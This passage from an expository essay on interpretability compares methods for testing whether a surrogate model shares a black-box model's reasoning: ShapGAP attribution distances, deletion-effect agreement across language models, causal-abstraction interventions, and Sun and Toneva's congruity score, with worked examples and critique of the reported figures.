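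Another approach is to compare which parts of an input each model relies on. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* (Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral, 2023) introduced ShapGAP because a surrogate can match a black box's predictions for different reasons. A doctor who trusted such a surrogate might pay attention to the wrong symptoms.

ShapGAP uses SHAP values, a common form of attribution. SHAP starts from a model's average prediction, adds an input's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the features. ShapGAP is the average distance between the two models' SHAP values over a dataset.

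Suppose two models both estimate a patient's risk at 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5. One gets the extra 0.3 entirely from blood pressure and the other entirely from age. Their predictions are identical, but the distance between their attributions is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

Mariotti and colleagues tested surrogates on breast cancer and bank credit data. Logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, matched the black box's predictions more often than decision trees did. But its ShapGAP was much larger, so they warn against using it as an explanation. This may be right, but the black box in the credit example was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so it is not surprising that a single tree gave similar attributions. Standard software also tends to compute attributions in log-odds for logistic regression and in probabilities for random forests.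 Unless someone converts them to the same scale, this difference alone will make ShapGAP large. The scale difference would have less effect on another version of ShapGAP they used, which compares only the direction of the attributions.

Researchers can calculate SHAP values from outputs alone, by querying both models with altered inputs. Comparing these values can therefore reveal that a surrogate uses age when the black box uses blood pressure, even if both features usually lead to the same errors. But because the comparison relies on outputs, it tests only the decision rule. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have identical exact SHAP values, even if they ran different algorithms.

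The results of Chlenski and colleagues on eleven language models also need careful interpretation. The median pair of models agreed more on answers to yes-or-no questions than on the effects of deleting sentences. The table shows the results when they separated the questions by the true answer, and then kept only those that both models got right. Each figure is the share of variation in one model that the other accounts for.

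| Questions | Leaning towards yes or no | Effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Much of the agreement on answers came from both models leaning towards the correct one. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, for example, agreement fell from 0.66 across all questions to 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by whether the correct answer was yes or no. Deletion tests compare each model with itself on the same question, so this shared tendency affects them less.

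The reversal in the last two rows is harder to interpret because keeping only questions that both models got right removes much of the variation in their leanings, which would lower the agreement even if the models were alike. Chlenski and colleagues present the reversal only as a useful diagnostic. Still, it fits poorly with an earlier abstract of the paper, which called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over findings about internal mechanisms. Here, weak agreement on how confidently to answer accompanied fairly good agreement on which sentences mattered.

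Median agreement on the effects of deleting sentences was 0.45, well above the 0.175 obtained by shuffling the effects and well below the 0.913 or more obtained by repeating the measurements, so the agreement was not just noise. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead, the median fell to 0.17. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the size of the deleted piece, and a claim that two models have the same reasons should specify that size.

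Average agreement can also hide cases where a surrogate is useful. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. The 63% serves as the floor does in a comparison of errors, and it accounts for a large part of Qwen's success.

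### Changing what happens inside the network

Chlenski and colleagues also examined the internals of the five models whose weights were available to them, and found that this access doesn't guarantee better evidence. The models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median agreement of 0.90, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how deletions affected another. Although the models attended to the same words, those words influenced their answers differently.

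A more direct test is to change the network's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Researchers match each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. The algorithm is a good description if changing a step has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

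Suppose a rule list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and a researcher thinks a group of units in the network represents this condition. She runs the network on a person with five prior offences and records the activity of those units. She then runs it on a person with one prior offence, but replaces the activity of the same units with the recorded values. If the network works like the rule list, it should now predict arrest for the second person. If nothing changes, either the network doesn't use the condition or she has chosen the wrong units.

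Such a test requires permission to read and change the network's internal activity, which users of most commercial models don't have, but it can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. Zhong and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they removed circles from their networks, and they found a difference that the networks' answers alone could not have shown.

A successful intervention still doesn't prove that the proposed algorithm is the right one. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a network may align with an algorithm it doesn't implement. They also cite research showing that several algorithms can fit the same part of a network, and that several parts can fit the same algorithm. The test also depends on someone having thought of the right algorithm.

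### Testing for a shared interpretation without stating it

Sun and Toneva try to avoid this last difficulty by asking whether two networks share an interpretation without working out what that interpretation is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test produces variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it performs the task. It then checks whether a network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 when the variant is closer about half the time, as expected if the two networks share an interpretation. It is 0 when the variant is always closer, in which case the interpretations probably differ.

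Sun and Toneva began with networks whose solutions they had written by hand. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions as transformers, four that sorted the list and two that counted to detect duplicates, and made 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting solutions and only 0.01 between the sorting and counting solutions. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed these differences, and there were few errors to compare.

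They then tested real language models on choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models solve this task with one circuit and Pythia models with another. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with those findings. This is weaker evidence than the toy task provided, because models in the same family also share training data and general design. Comparing models from one family that solved the task in different ways would be a better test. Sun and Toneva also found unexpectedly high congruity between two of the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 models, which they could explain only tentatively.

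Like κ, intermediate congruity scores are hard to interpret without a reference level. For example, GPT-2's prediction of ordinary next words had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech, although these are not obviously the same task.

The method requires the internal activity of both models, and someone must identify which parts don't affect the task. A rule list has no such activity. But Sun and Toneva built their six solutions in a programming language that converts simple procedures into transformers, and researchers could perhaps convert a rule list the same way and compare it with the black-box network. On the toy task, Sun and Toneva compared only variants of the hand-written solutions with one another, so it is unclear how well the test would work between a converted rule list and a large trained network.
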